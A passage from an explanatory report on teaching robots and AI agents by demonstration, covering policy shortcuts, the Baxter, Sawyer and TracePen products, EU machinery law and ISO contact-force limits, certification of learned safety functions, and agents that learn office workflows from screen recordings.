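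Engineers can test for such shortcuts, as Fei and Cui did, but testing takes much longer outside a simulator. Cui and colleagues made 500 attempts per condition. At one minute per attempt, a real arm would need more than eight hours for each condition, and about 19 days of continuous running to test 11 properties at five levels each. Testing one change at a time is also not enough, because Fei and colleagues found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects predicted. Engineers would also have to repeat at least some of the tests after each round of fine-tuning, since new training can alter behaviour that earlier tests covered.

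Building some structure back into the policy does not necessarily solve the problem. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy with separate modules for *what* to handle and *where* it is. Rewording the instruction no longer affected the part of the network that moves the arm. But when the researchers rearranged the objects, success fell from 88.6% to 67.3%. The system still marked the targets' correct positions but could not reliably produce the right motions for them. When the researchers moved the camera, success fell to 9.8%.

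Current evidence suggests that pretraining is a reasonable source of assumptions about ordinary objects in ordinary arrangements, where mistakes do little harm and someone notices them, but a poor source for requirements specific to a single job. At Erlangen, the most important requirement was that nothing stick up above the product, and 65% of the failed attempts violated it. The policy's only exposure to this rule was as a pattern in the demonstrations. The cameras often had a poor view of the objects, and the manual could hide small accessories.

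The Siemens engineers also fixed the box and the bin in place and added lights to keep the scene constant. People shake the bag to settle its contents, but the engineers left this step out because the policy had no memory of its previous actions and handled repeated movements badly. A sensor above the box could detect protruding parts before the lid closes, but someone would first have to set the permitted height.

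## Baxter and TracePen: two commercial products taught by showing

Rethink Robotics, a Boston company that sold hand-taught robots from 2012, built assumptions about factory work into its products, whereas nobody wrote the rule about protruding parts into the policy at Erlangen. Its first robot, Baxter, had two arms, five cameras and a screen for a face, and cost $22,000. The one-armed Sawyer followed in 2015. The company had raised $149.5 million by the time it closed in October 2018 (Crowe, 2018, *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*).

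### What the worker showed

In September 2012, Rethink co-founder Rodney Brooks taught Baxter to move a small part across a bench. As Xconomy's *Rod Brooks and Rethink Reveal an Industrial Robot for the Masses* describes, he first chose a few operations from a menu, using buttons and dials on the robot's arm. He then guided the arm to the part, pressed a button to close the fingers, guided the arm a few feet away and opened the fingers. The robot could repeat the job with or without its cameras. If someone moved the part, the arm groped for it.

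The menu supplied information that the movement alone would have left open. When a user tells a robot to pick up an object that its cameras can recognise, she also tells it that the grasp is relative to the object. Even if a stop held the part in one place during teaching, the robot would not define the grasp by a fixed distance from the bin.

In 2012, Vanguard Plastics, a small manufacturer in Connecticut, tried using Baxter to move parts from a conveyor to a table. Its president said shipping and receiving staff had no trouble programming the robot, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* (2012). The firm's 24 conventional robots were faster and more accurate, but each could take up to a day to program and grabbed at empty space if anything was out of place.

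### Where the "common sense" came from

Rethink Robotics (2012) advertised "Robots with Common Sense" and used the phrase as a trademark. In *Interview With The Creators Of Baxter* (Wong, 2013), a company executive says that such a robot "knows what you want and does what you expect". The examples were more modest: Baxter detected the height of a table and the speed of a conveyor without being told, and it carried on after missing a part. If it dropped an object, it fetched another before trying to finish the task, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Rethink Robotics Revolutionizes Manufacturing with Humanoid Robot*.

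The company's patent application, *Training and Operating Industrial Robots* (Blumberg, Brooks and colleagues, 2013), explains how such behaviour could work. It describes a library of prototypes for tasks, objects and places, which engineers write in advance. Each prototype has slots for the information it needs. During teaching, the robot copies a prototype and fills its slots using default assumptions, what its cameras and other sensors detect, and what the trainer shows or enters. It can leave some slots open until it does the job.

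In the 2015 patent by Blumberg and colleagues, for example, "put down" has slots for the object, the location and the height of approach. A cardboard box has slots for the maximum number of objects and the way to deposit them, and a generic object has slots for its appearance and the angle of the grasp. A worker who puts one cup in a box doesn't have to demonstrate that boxes fill up, because the box prototype already has a slot for the maximum.

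This is close to the skill templates that Villagrossi and colleagues tested, except that the robot fills in more of the values. It works as long as the job resembles one the engineers anticipated. Until version 3.2, Baxter's software apparently required every task to include picking something up and putting it down. Generation Robots' *Intera v3.2 is available for Baxter robot* lists the ability to create a task without a pick and place as a new feature, useful for work that involves no gripping.

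### From assumptions to settings

A software update in May 2014 gave users three settings for how closely the arm followed the recorded waypoints, according to The Fabricator's *Software platform introduced to power robot* (2014). "Explicit" made the arm follow them closely, "express" treated them as rough guidelines so that it could move faster, and "balanced" was the standard setting. These settings let users specify a tolerance that the demonstration could not convey.

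Sawyer's instructions go further, in that the user's movement of the arm supplies only the poses. In a tutorial on what the company called "train by demonstration", Rethink Robotics has the user guide the arm to a pose and then add each step from a menu. She closes the gripper by setting a signal to "true", after a wait that defaults to five seconds.

A quicker method relied on defaults. When the user pressed the grasp button, the robot suggested a pick, and once it held a part it suggested a place. If the pick failed, the robot tried once more by default. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 99%, but retrying doesn't help when the tray is empty. For such cases, another Rethink Robotics tutorial shows how to build a counter, a check on whether the gripper is holding anything, and an error message after two failures. The user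 also enters the part's mass, which the robot needs to calculate its paths.

For patterns, a prototype reduces the information the user has to supply but doesn't eliminate it. Blumberg and colleagues note that a conventional program for packing objects in a three-by-four grid needs twelve sets of coordinates, plus the filling order and approach directions. Stodt explains in *Training Patterns on the Robot Screen* that on Sawyer, the user guides the arm to the four corners and enters the number of rows and columns. The user also chooses the starting direction and whether the arm snakes or zigzags through the grid. The robot calculates the remaining positions but doesn't infer the pattern from a few examples.

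### What customers wanted from a robot that learns

Brooks said in 2014 that some customers were uncomfortable with a robot that learned. Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* gives the example of Baxter learning to recognise cups and pick them up from the inside by spreading its fingers. To these customers, that meant the robot was doing something on the factory floor that nobody had dictated or documented. "They want to know exactly what the machine is doing at all times," Brooks said. Rethink responded by letting them run Baxter from programmable logic controllers, the devices that have coordinated factory machines since the 1960s.

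Brooks attributed the discomfort to habits from the era of large, dangerous robots, and expected it to fade once a factory had 20 Baxters. But the customers had good reason for concern, because a manager who has to explain a damaged batch needs to know which rule the robot was following, and a rule the robot worked out by itself may not be documented. The evidence is Brooks's summary of what customers said, and he reported no case in which Baxter had learned a wrong rule.

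Customers also assumed that the robot should do a job exactly as a person does it. Brooks told Xconomy that this was a mistake because Baxter had less dexterity and poorer vision. The disagreement was over the old question of what to imitate. Customers expected the robot to copy a person's method, while the manufacturer wanted it to achieve the same result, and a hand-guided demonstration is consistent with both.

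### Why Rethink closed

Crowe interviewed a dozen former distributors and integrators, the firms that sold Rethink's robots and installed them in factories. ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* adds the views of customers and of Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on the board. The table groups their complaints and one from Brooks by cause.

| Cause | What people reported |
|---|---|
| Imprecise hardware | All the integrators named the springy joints as a major reason. Two Baxters loading machines at Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator, missed their marks. |
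| Speed | At one factory, Baxter remained 10 or 20% slower than a human worker. A manager at Cox Container found Universal Robots' arms much faster and smoother than his Sawyer. |
| Price | None of those interviewed complained about it. Sawyer cost about $26,000 with accessories, while Universal's robots started closer to $50,000. |
| Accessories and support | Cox had a local workshop make its gripper. Rethink could not help with that or with a faulty software upgrade. |
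| Demand | Manufacturers rarely rearranged their lines and saw little use for a second arm. |
| Finance | Sales fell short, and a Chinese buyer withdrew for fear that US regulators would object. |
| Unspecified task | Nobody reported a failure with this cause. |

Rethink chose the springy joints deliberately. In each joint, the motor turned the arm through a spring, which softened collisions, let the robot measure force from the spring's deformation, and allowed Rethink to use cheaper motors and gearboxes. The robot was supposed to use touch to make up for its lack of precision, for example when aligning a circuit board on a testing device. Maeder later judged that customers wanted an arm that returned to exactly the same place every time, and that the software needed to compensate for the springs cost more than expected.

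Guiding an arm to the fixture of a cutting machine shows it where the part goes. If the arm then returns several millimetres off, the problem is the arm's imprecision rather than ambiguity in the demonstration, so another demonstration won't help.

A former partner told Crowe that Rethink described Sawyer's features as finished, but that they worked only in a very narrow range of applications. Hidden assumptions could explain this, since software that relies on prototypes would fail in this way when a job didn't match them. Ordinary bugs could also explain it, and the partner did not say which features were at fault.

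Maeder's remark about demand matters more for teaching by demonstration in general, because it challenges the usual economic case for the method. Suppose a hand-taught robot saves one day of programming at each changeover but takes 20% longer per part than a rival. Over 250 working days, it falls about 42 days of output behind. The faster teaching makes up for that only if the line changes about 42 times a year, or nearly every week. A factory can recover some of the lost output by running the robot longer. Brooks described a site where Baxter added finished products to a pile, so it didn't have to keep pace with anyone, and where the heat made people reluctant to do the job. If such a robot takes 20% longer per part than a person, it needs 9.6 hours to match the person's output in eight.

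Operators can also teach Universal Robots' arms by hand, but those arms sold much better than Rethink's. Numatic Engineering, a Californian integrator, sold no Rethink robots in its first 12 months as a distributor. After it signed with Universal, it sold one Universal arm in the first week and 18 in the first year. Universal had sold more than 8,000 arms by the end of 2015, while Rethink had passed 1,000 that September, many of them to universities. The comparison isn't controlled, but it makes it unlikely that manufacturers were rejecting hand guiding itself.

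Ilian Bonev, a robotics professor who owned two Baxters, criticised the teaching method in Robohub's *What's the legacy of Rethink Robotics?* (2018), arguing that a robot for non-engineers need not be programmable only by demonstration. He credits Universal Robots with starting from a fairly standard arm and a simple interface, then gradually improving both. His criticism fits Baxter better than Sawyer, which users could also program on a computer.

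Some of the robots did useful work. Cox's manager was happy with how Sawyer packed half-gallon containers, but Cox was the only one of ASME's four customers still using its Rethink robot. Of the others, Rapid-Line sold its Baxters when orders fell for the light part they handled, and one customer never used its robot because the job it was bought for disappeared. The German automation group Hahn bought Rethink's technology within weeks of the closure and kept offering Sawyer.

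### TracePen's second step

Wandelbots, which grew out of the Technical University of Dresden in 2017, let users demonstrate a task without the robot. They moved its TracePen, a digital pen, along the path the robot should follow. Haltian, which helped develop the pen, describes the aim in *TracePen* as making robots easy for non-experts to work with. The study by Maric and colleagues suggests why the pen could appeal, since people drew lines faster and straighter with a tracked marker than by pushing a robot arm.

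TracePen recorded a path, but the user still had to set keyframes on it in an app and choose the type of move between them. These choices separated the path the user intended from the wobble of their hand, which the recording alone could not do.

Suppose a user traces a glue seam 300 mm long, and the recorded path bows 2 mm in the middle. If the edge is straight, the bow is an error, and she can remove it by using a straight move between keyframes at the two ends. If the edge is curved, the same edit puts the glue up to 2 mm off. Adding a third keyframe in the middle would reduce the largest error to about 0.5 mm, because for a shallow curve the error falls with the square of the number of straight segments. The recording is the same in both cases, but the user can choose the right edit because she can see the edge.

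Keyframes and move types help with tolerance but don't determine what the path is relative to, so someone still has to attach the path to the part and provide a way to locate the part. The user also has to understand what she has changed. She might replace her drawn line with a straight move and assume that the robot will still follow the line, like the participant in Ajaykumar and Huang's study who was wrong about what the robot had saved.

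Wandelbots gave up the pen in about 2023. Wandelbots (2024) reports that roughly a third of the workforce left when it dropped hardware, although the company had raised about €115 million and won customers such as BMW and Volkswagen. It now concentrates on software for simulating, programming and operating robots. Wandelbots' *Pioneering Robotic Democratization Gears Up* (2024) calls the change a "radical strategic shift" and mentions a new target audience but does not mention any technical fault in the pen. The company kept the part of its business in which users specify what a robot should do and abandoned the device that recorded their movements. The decision may have had more to do with the cost of making hardware than with the quality of the recordings.

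## What safety standards and law require of a taught task

A worker can re-teach a robot like Sawyer in minutes, but someone then has to judge whether the new motion could injure anybody. The recording doesn't help, because successful demonstrations contain very little information about limits. In factories, the limits that protect people come mainly from safety standards and machinery law, and engineers build them in separately from the teaching.

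### What engineers assess

The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot alone, as partly completed machinery. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the *robot application*, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. ISO sells the full text and makes only the definitions, scope and table of contents public.

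Because the definition includes the task program and the workpieces, a path that a worker records by hand is part of the machine under assessment, and so are the gripper and the parts it handles. ISO points out that a small load such as a hot metal bolt can be harmful while a large box of paper tissues is not, so no list could cover the hazards of every application.

For the same reason, the 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" only to applications. Robot makers agree. Universal Robots' *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* states that "a robot in itself is never safe", since the same arm could hold a blowtorch one day and a soft suction cup the next. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the company's compliance officer, Roberta Nelson Shea, asks whether a weak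 robot handling a knife is acceptable. This view is correct, because a knife can injure someone even when the arm's force is limited, but it also suits manufacturers, because it leaves much of the responsibility with whoever builds the application.

### Who is responsible

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The two laws divide responsibility in much the same way. The table combines the regulation with *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

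| Who | Responsible for | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | The robot as partly completed machinery | Declaration of incorporation |
| Integrator, who builds the application | The complete machine and its risk assessment | Declaration of conformity, with the CE mark |
| Employer | Safe use at the workplace | Workplace risk assessment |

One company can have several of these roles. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer of that cell.

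The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to determine how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards and estimate how severe and how likely an injury would be. The manufacturer must first design hazards out where possible, then add protective measures against those that remain, and use warnings only for the risks that are left. Standards are voluntary, but a machine that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially listed) is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

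In Germany, only people with the relevant expertise may carry out the employer's assessment, and DGUV reminds employers who lack it to seek advice. Programming by demonstration lets workers without robotics knowledge teach a robot, but many of them would not be qualified to approve the result.

### Teaching within reach of the arm

Teaching by hand brings a person close to a moving arm, sometimes with the usual protection switched off. The Machinery Regulation sets four conditions for operating a machine in that state:

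- The selected mode must disable all other modes.
- Hazardous movements may happen only while someone keeps a control actuated.
- They may happen only under reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences.
- Nobody may be able to trigger them by acting on the machine's sensors, whether deliberately or by accident.

Hand guiding is hard to reconcile with the last condition, because many robots move the arm when their sensors detect a push. If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the manufacturer may use other measures that keep the work area safe.

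On most industrial robots, this control is an enabling switch, and the arm stops when the operator lets go of it. DGUV says a robot can do without one if its limits on speed, force and range make programming just as safe. But people can usually adjust those limits, for example for a new part, and DGUV wants them to use an enabling switch when they do. It therefore considers a robot without one normally unacceptable.

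The regulation prohibits operators and the machine from changing safety settings, including during a "learning phase", if the change could create a hazard. For example, a worker may demonstrate a faster path, but the demonstration must not raise the speed limit above which the safety system stops the arm.

### A sharp part at head height

Suppose a robot arm carries a metal bracket with a sharp corner from a conveyor to a fixture. The arm uses *power and force limiting*, which restricts how hard it can hit or squeeze someone and lets it work without a fence. The original path runs at hand height, with the padded side of the gripper in front. A crate now blocks the way, so a worker re-teaches the path. She lifts the bracket over the crate and turns the arm's wrist, so the bracket passes the place where a colleague checks parts with its sharp corner in front. The colleague is on a break, and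 the demonstration goes well.

To identify hazards, an assessor looks for ways the moving bracket could hit a person. DGUV lists typical situations, such as leaning in to watch, reaching in by reflex, dealing with a fault and picking up a fallen part. The colleague could do any of these with his face near the bracket's path. The bracket could also slip out of the gripper, and it would now fall from a greater height.

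**Comparing the contact with the limits.** The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 adopted DGUV's limits for contact in 2016. ISO has since incorporated most of that specification into Part 2 of ISO 10218, which has an annex on contact limits. A new assessment should use the current annex, whose figures may differ from these:

| Body region | Force when clamped | Pressure when clamped | Allowance for a brief impact |
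|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | None |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | None |
| Neck | 150 N | 140–210 N/cm² | Twice the values |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | Twice the values |

A rough calculation shows how much the body region matters. Treat the face as a spring of stiffness *k*, and the arm with its load as a mass *m* moving at speed *v*. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the motion, then ½*mv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), and the peak force is

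*F* = *v*√(*km*).

DGUV uses a spring of 75 newtons per millimetre to represent both the face and the hand. With a moving mass of 5 kg and a speed of 0.25 metres per second, the peak force is about 153 newtons. The limit for a brief impact to the hand is 280 newtons, so a blunt contact with the hand on the original path is acceptable. The limit for the face is only 65 newtons, so contact with the face on the new path exceeds it, even though nobody has changed the robot's speed or force settings.

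Slowing the arm to 0.1 metres per second would solve the problem for a blunt surface, but not for the corner. If the corner touches the skin over one square millimetre, a force of 1.1 newtons reaches the pressure limit for the face. By the same formula, the arm would have to slow to about 2 millimetres per second to stay within that limit. A leading corner would also be unacceptable at hand height, where the clamping limits allow only 2 to 3 newtons over such a small area.

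DGUV's guidance is stricter than the table suggests. The layout should generally rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and there must never be contact with sensitive areas such as the eyes and larynx. The best remedy is to move the crate and return to the lower path. If the crate has to stay, the worker could take the bracket around it at hand height, with the corner turned away from her colleague.

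The integrator can also set a safety-rated ceiling that stops the arm from rising above, say, chest height. If that ceiling had been in place from the start, the worker could not have run the new path. A transparent screen is another option. A warning sign about keeping heads back is the weakest remedy and can only supplement the others.

If the robot could still touch a person, an assessor has to measure the force and pressure of that contact. The assessor fixes a measuring device in the robot's path, with a spring that represents the body region, and lets the arm hit or press against the device. The device records force at least 1,000 times a second and also measures pressure. The application fails if either exceeds its limit.

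The measurement must not rely on a speed that only the task program sets. Suppose the new path runs at 0.25 metres per second, but the safety system would allow 0.5. The assessor has to test at 0.5, where the same calculation gives 306 newtons, too much even for a hand. A gentle demonstration therefore doesn't reduce the assessed force unless someone also lowers the safety system's speed limit.

To sign off on a taught task, the assessor updates the risk assessment and records the measured values and the settings that produced them. The worker who taught the path should not approve it unless she has the expertise to assess it. The RIA, then the US robot industry's trade association, published a technical report on measuring contact force and pressure (RIA, 2018).

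### Whether every new path needs a new assessment

DGUV names a program change as a reason to measure contact forces again. The program is also part of the application, so after a change the existing risk assessment may no longer describe the running machine. Someone should therefore at least check every new path against it. A full reassessment is necessary only if the path goes outside what the existing one covered.

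A larger change can also shift legal responsibility. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a *substantial modification* to a machine takes on the manufacturer's obligations for it, including the risk assessment, technical documentation and declaration of conformity. The modification can be physical or digital, so a taught path could qualify. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

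For the bracket, the outcome depends on what the factory does next. The table gives a reading of the definition, not an official ruling.

| Response to the new path | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Teach a lower path within the assessed limits | No |
| Put up a fixed screen | Probably not, because the safety control system stays the same |
| Add a scanner that stops the arm when someone approaches | Probably, if the manufacturer did not plan for it |

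This gives the factory an incentive to choose the screen, because the scanner brings more paperwork even though it may protect people better. The factory has to make the path safe in every case, because the employer's duties don't depend on whether the modification is substantial.

### Objections about cost and small changes

Robotiq's *How safety levels are decided for cobots* reports that Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots called the contact limits "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous" at a 2018 event. At the same event, Jeff Burnstein of the Association for Advancing Automation described how a supposedly safe cobot almost broke his hand.

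The origin of the limits only partly supports Østergaard. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the limits correspond to the onset of either pain or injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. For pressure, researchers measured when 100 people began to feel pain, and DGUV set the limits at the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of those people would already feel pain at the limit. That is hardly cautious, although pain begins well before serious injury. The force limits are less certain because they came from a review of 180 publications. DGUV has since commissioned impact tests to check them.

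The time and money spent on repeated assessment are a stronger objection, especially for small firms that change products often. If hand teaching saves a day of programming at each changeover but checking the new path takes half a day, the firm loses half the benefit and may also have to pay an outside expert for the check.

An integrator can reduce this burden by assessing a range of paths in advance. The integrator might allow any path below chest height, at up to 0.25 metres per second, with any part from a list of blunt parts, and use safety functions to enforce the height and speed limits. If the instructions describe re-teaching within this range, the manufacturer has foreseen it, and a worker who stays within the range would need only a short check. DGUV also accepts that a well-prepared application may need measurements at only a few contact points.

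The list of parts is the weak point, because the safety system can enforce limits on height and speed but usually can't detect that a new part has a sharper corner. A worker who swaps a rounded bracket for a pointed one can go outside the assessed range without changing the robot's path.

### Robots that learn under the Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves before sale, including ordinary robot applications, whether the task program comes from an engineer, a demonstration or a neural network. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated, for a few categories of machinery. Two of these cover "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. For a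 built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system.

A *safety function* is a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it, such as stopping the arm when someone comes near. Moving a bracket to a fixture is not a safety function. The table applies the rules to four examples and is again an interpretation.

| Learned system | Safety function? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
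| Task-parameterized model that places parts | No | Manufacturer |
| Vision-language-action policy that packs bags | No | Manufacturer |
| Camera network that stops the arm near people and keeps learning | Yes | Notified body |
| The same network, fixed after training | Yes | Depends on whether it counts as self-evolving |

The last row matters because developers usually stop training a network before they deliver it. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", which could be read to cover any system whose behaviour came from machine learning, or only those that continue to change in use.

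The difference may have little effect for now. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the regulation. The manufacturer of a network that detects people would therefore probably need a notified body under either reading.

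Some requirements apply to self-evolving machines even if the learning has no safety function. The risk assessment must cover hazards from foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour. The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

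### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of requirements on AI safety components in machinery. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the act where only a few provisions apply directly. The European Commission must write the corresponding requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may show compliance through standards written for the AI Act.

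The amendments also narrow what counts as a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety do not have one. A robot policy that only packs bags would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

This is open to some dispute because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that could throw a heavy part might meet that test. But high-risk status for machinery also depends on whether the product requires third-party assessment, and a policy without a safety function usually wouldn't trigger that requirement.

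KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change as a late proposal that long remained contentious. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that it temporarily leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules for safety functions. The objection is partly right, because all of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027 and the protection will now arrive a year later. But the omnibus delayed the rules for AI in other products to August 2028 as well, and the Machinery Regulation's provisions on learning start in January 2027. The gap for machinery would become serious if the Commission missed its deadline.

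Manufacturers wanted more time for those provisions too. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups argued that companies and authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. The unclear meaning of "self-evolving" gives their argument some support. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) defended the provisions in reply, because AI in safety functions can behave unpredictably if developers don't design, test and monitor it properly.

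### Why learned safety functions are hard to certify

Safety functions must work even when part of the control system fails. For power and force limiting, DGUV requires category 3 and performance level d, as defined in ISO 13849-1. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the function, usually because two channels monitor each other. Performance level d allows one dangerous failure in roughly one to ten million hours.

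Engineers cannot confirm such a rate by watching a robot work. To be 95% confident of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, they would need about three million hours of operation without one, or some 340 years with one robot. They instead rely on redundancy and on known failure rates for components. This approach is hard to apply to a neural network, which can fail to detect a person even when all its hardware is working.

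In 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that distinguishes AI that engineers can assess with existing functional-safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The two organisations have been developing a more detailed follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A separate standard on quality management for AI providers gives a presumption of conformity with parts of the AI Act, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Good quality management doesn't establish that a particular network will detect a person.

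The practical solution is to keep learning out of the safety functions. A conventional safety controller monitors the arm's speed, force and position and stops the arm if any of them reaches a fixed limit, whatever the task program commands. A factory can then run a taught path, or a large learned policy that nobody fully understands, as long as every movement within those limits is acceptably safe.

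American factories can follow much the same approach because the US standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts of the revised ISO 10218. The standard is voluntary, and the federal workplace safety regulator has no rules specific to robots. Employers still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and a widely used standard helps show which hazards the industry recognises.

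### Whether a certified robot has learned the right task

Certification sets limits on a robot's speed, force, operating space and stopping, but it generally does not establish that the robot learned the intended task. The strongest support for this reading is the Machinery Regulation, which defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A circuit board that sits loosely on its pins injures nobody near the robot, so an arm that left every board loose could probably still carry a valid CE mark.

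The regulation says machines must be "fit for their function", but this is part of a rule about operating them without putting people at risk. It also requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task, but what this rules out depends on how someone defines the task. If the definition is "move parts from the belt to the fixture", a robot that learned the wrong reference is still carrying out its defined task, though badly.

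Safety and task quality are no longer separate when a mistake in the task can hurt someone. The regulation forbids a machine to drop or eject what it holds, so a poor grasp on a heavy part is a safety problem as well as a quality problem. A robot that presses too hard on a battery might start a fire. The risk assessment has to cover such errors, so the assessor must either know what the robot learned or guard against the worst it could do. A loose board could also endanger a cyclist months later, but that risk belongs to the safety assessment of the bicycle rather than the robot.

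Acceptance tests cover much of the rest. The buyer and the integrator agree on what counts as success, and the robot has to achieve it before the buyer takes over the cell. Ten successful attempts are weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, the buyer needs 299 successes in a row, because a robot that fails 1% of the time has a just under 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of achieving that.

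A robot that has learned the wrong reference can still succeed 299 times if a stop holds every part in the same place. The test therefore has to include parts that halt short of the stop, and any other variation the buyer expects in production. The 1% figure also applies only to the mix of conditions tested, and if a worker re-teaches the path, at least part of the result is no longer valid.

Quality control catches errors that appear later. For example, a force sensor can check each board as it goes onto its pins. Factories increasingly use learned vision systems for such inspections, and the amended AI Act does not treat these systems as safety components if they check only quality. No notified body will test whether the inspection camera can recognise a loose board, so the factory has to do that itself, using boards deliberately left loose.

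## Instructing AI agents by example and by prompt

An office worker can now teach software much as a factory worker teaches a robot arm. She records herself doing a job on her computer, and an AI agent (an AI model that uses software or other tools to carry out multi-step tasks) then does the next job of that kind. The recording consists of clicks and keystrokes instead of joint angles, but it leaves out the same kinds of information as a robot demonstration.

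Suppose she records how she processes an invoice. She opens the third line in a list of unpaid invoices, an €840 bill for a printer from a new supplier. She glances at a delivery note on her desk, enters the amount, sends the invoice to her manager and schedules the payment once he approves it. The next day, the list contains a €120 bill for paper from a supplier that the firm has used for years.

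| In the recording | Readings that fit | Kind of omission |
|---|---|---|
| She clicks the third line | The third line, the oldest invoice, or this supplier's invoice | Reference |
| The amount matches the invoice exactly | It must match to the cent, or rounding is fine | Tolerance |
| She pauses before typing | She checked the delivery, or she was distracted | Unseen quantity |
| She sends it to her manager | Every invoice needs approval, or only some do | Condition |
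| She pays once, to the account on the invoice | Never pay twice, never pay into an account that has changed | Limit |

The approval step shows how quickly the number of possible rules grows. The printer invoice was large, came from a new supplier and was for equipment. Each of these three features might or might not be a condition for requiring approval, which gives 2³ = 8 possible rules, including "always require approval". The recording fits all eight, and so would recordings of ten more large equipment invoices from new suppliers.

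If she also records the paper invoice, all three features change at once. If she sends that one to her manager too, "always" is the only rule left. But if she pays it directly, seven rules remain, because any of the features could have made the difference. Changing one feature at a time halves the number of possible rules with each recording, so three more recordings identify her rule, provided she follows it consistently.

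The recordings still don't show what amount counts as large. If €840 needs approval and €120 doesn't, the threshold could be anywhere in between, and narrowing it down to within €10 would take seven more recordings, even if each one halved the gap. The user could instead tell the agent "over €500".

*ValiAssist* (2026), which applies teaching by example to feedback on students' programs, describes two ways older software handled such ambiguity. FlashFill and SMARTedit ranked the programs that fit the examples, while Wrangler and SUGILITE showed users previews or asked them for confirmation. *ValiAssist* also notes that an instructor's revision to a piece of feedback shows what should change, but not when the same change should apply again. The worker's approval step leaves this unspecified too.

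### Products that learn from a recording

The 18 December 2025 entry in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* lists a feature for recording a workflow in the browser. OpenAI's equivalent for the Mac followed in June 2026, according to the commentary *Record and Replay* (2026).

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* describes how its agent Codex watches a user do a job once, such as filing an expense, and drafts a *skill*, a set of written instructions covering when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI advises users to explain, before recording, which inputs might vary, and afterwards to add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points.

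Anthropic's desktop version also records the user's voice. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking during the recording, because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. The user can read the proposed skill before saving it.

Both companies therefore rely on the worker to supply what the recording lacks, as Wandelbots did when it had TracePen users set keyframes. This is easier with a written skill than with a large robot policy, because the worker can read an instruction such as "send every invoice to the manager" and correct it. She is less likely to notice a missing instruction, such as what to do when a supplier's bank account has changed.

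Screen position is the easiest reading of the invoice example to rule out. *Work2Skill* (2026) presents a recorder that stores the name and role of each control the user clicks, where the software makes them available. A click at a certain point on the screen is then recorded as a click on "Send for approval". *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) reports that procedures taught to its agent keep working when the layout shifts. But a button's name doesn't explain why the worker opened that particular invoice.

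What the recorder captures makes a large difference. In *Work2Skill*, withholding the screenshots, the descriptions of controls or the log of keystrokes from the model that wrote the skills lowered the share of tasks completed by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bosch's robot similarly needed its force sensor to learn how to press a circuit board.

### What a demonstration adds

*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, tested an agent on 33 office tasks that each involved three to five applications. A single demonstration raised its success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. Without one, the agent often stopped partway through the job.

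In one example, a demonstration kept an agent from changing the wrong object. The agent had to set which bullet a character in a computer game fires. Without a demonstration, it found the right bullet file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level instead of to the template for all copies. The two operations look almost identical on screen, but the demonstration showed someone opening the template first.

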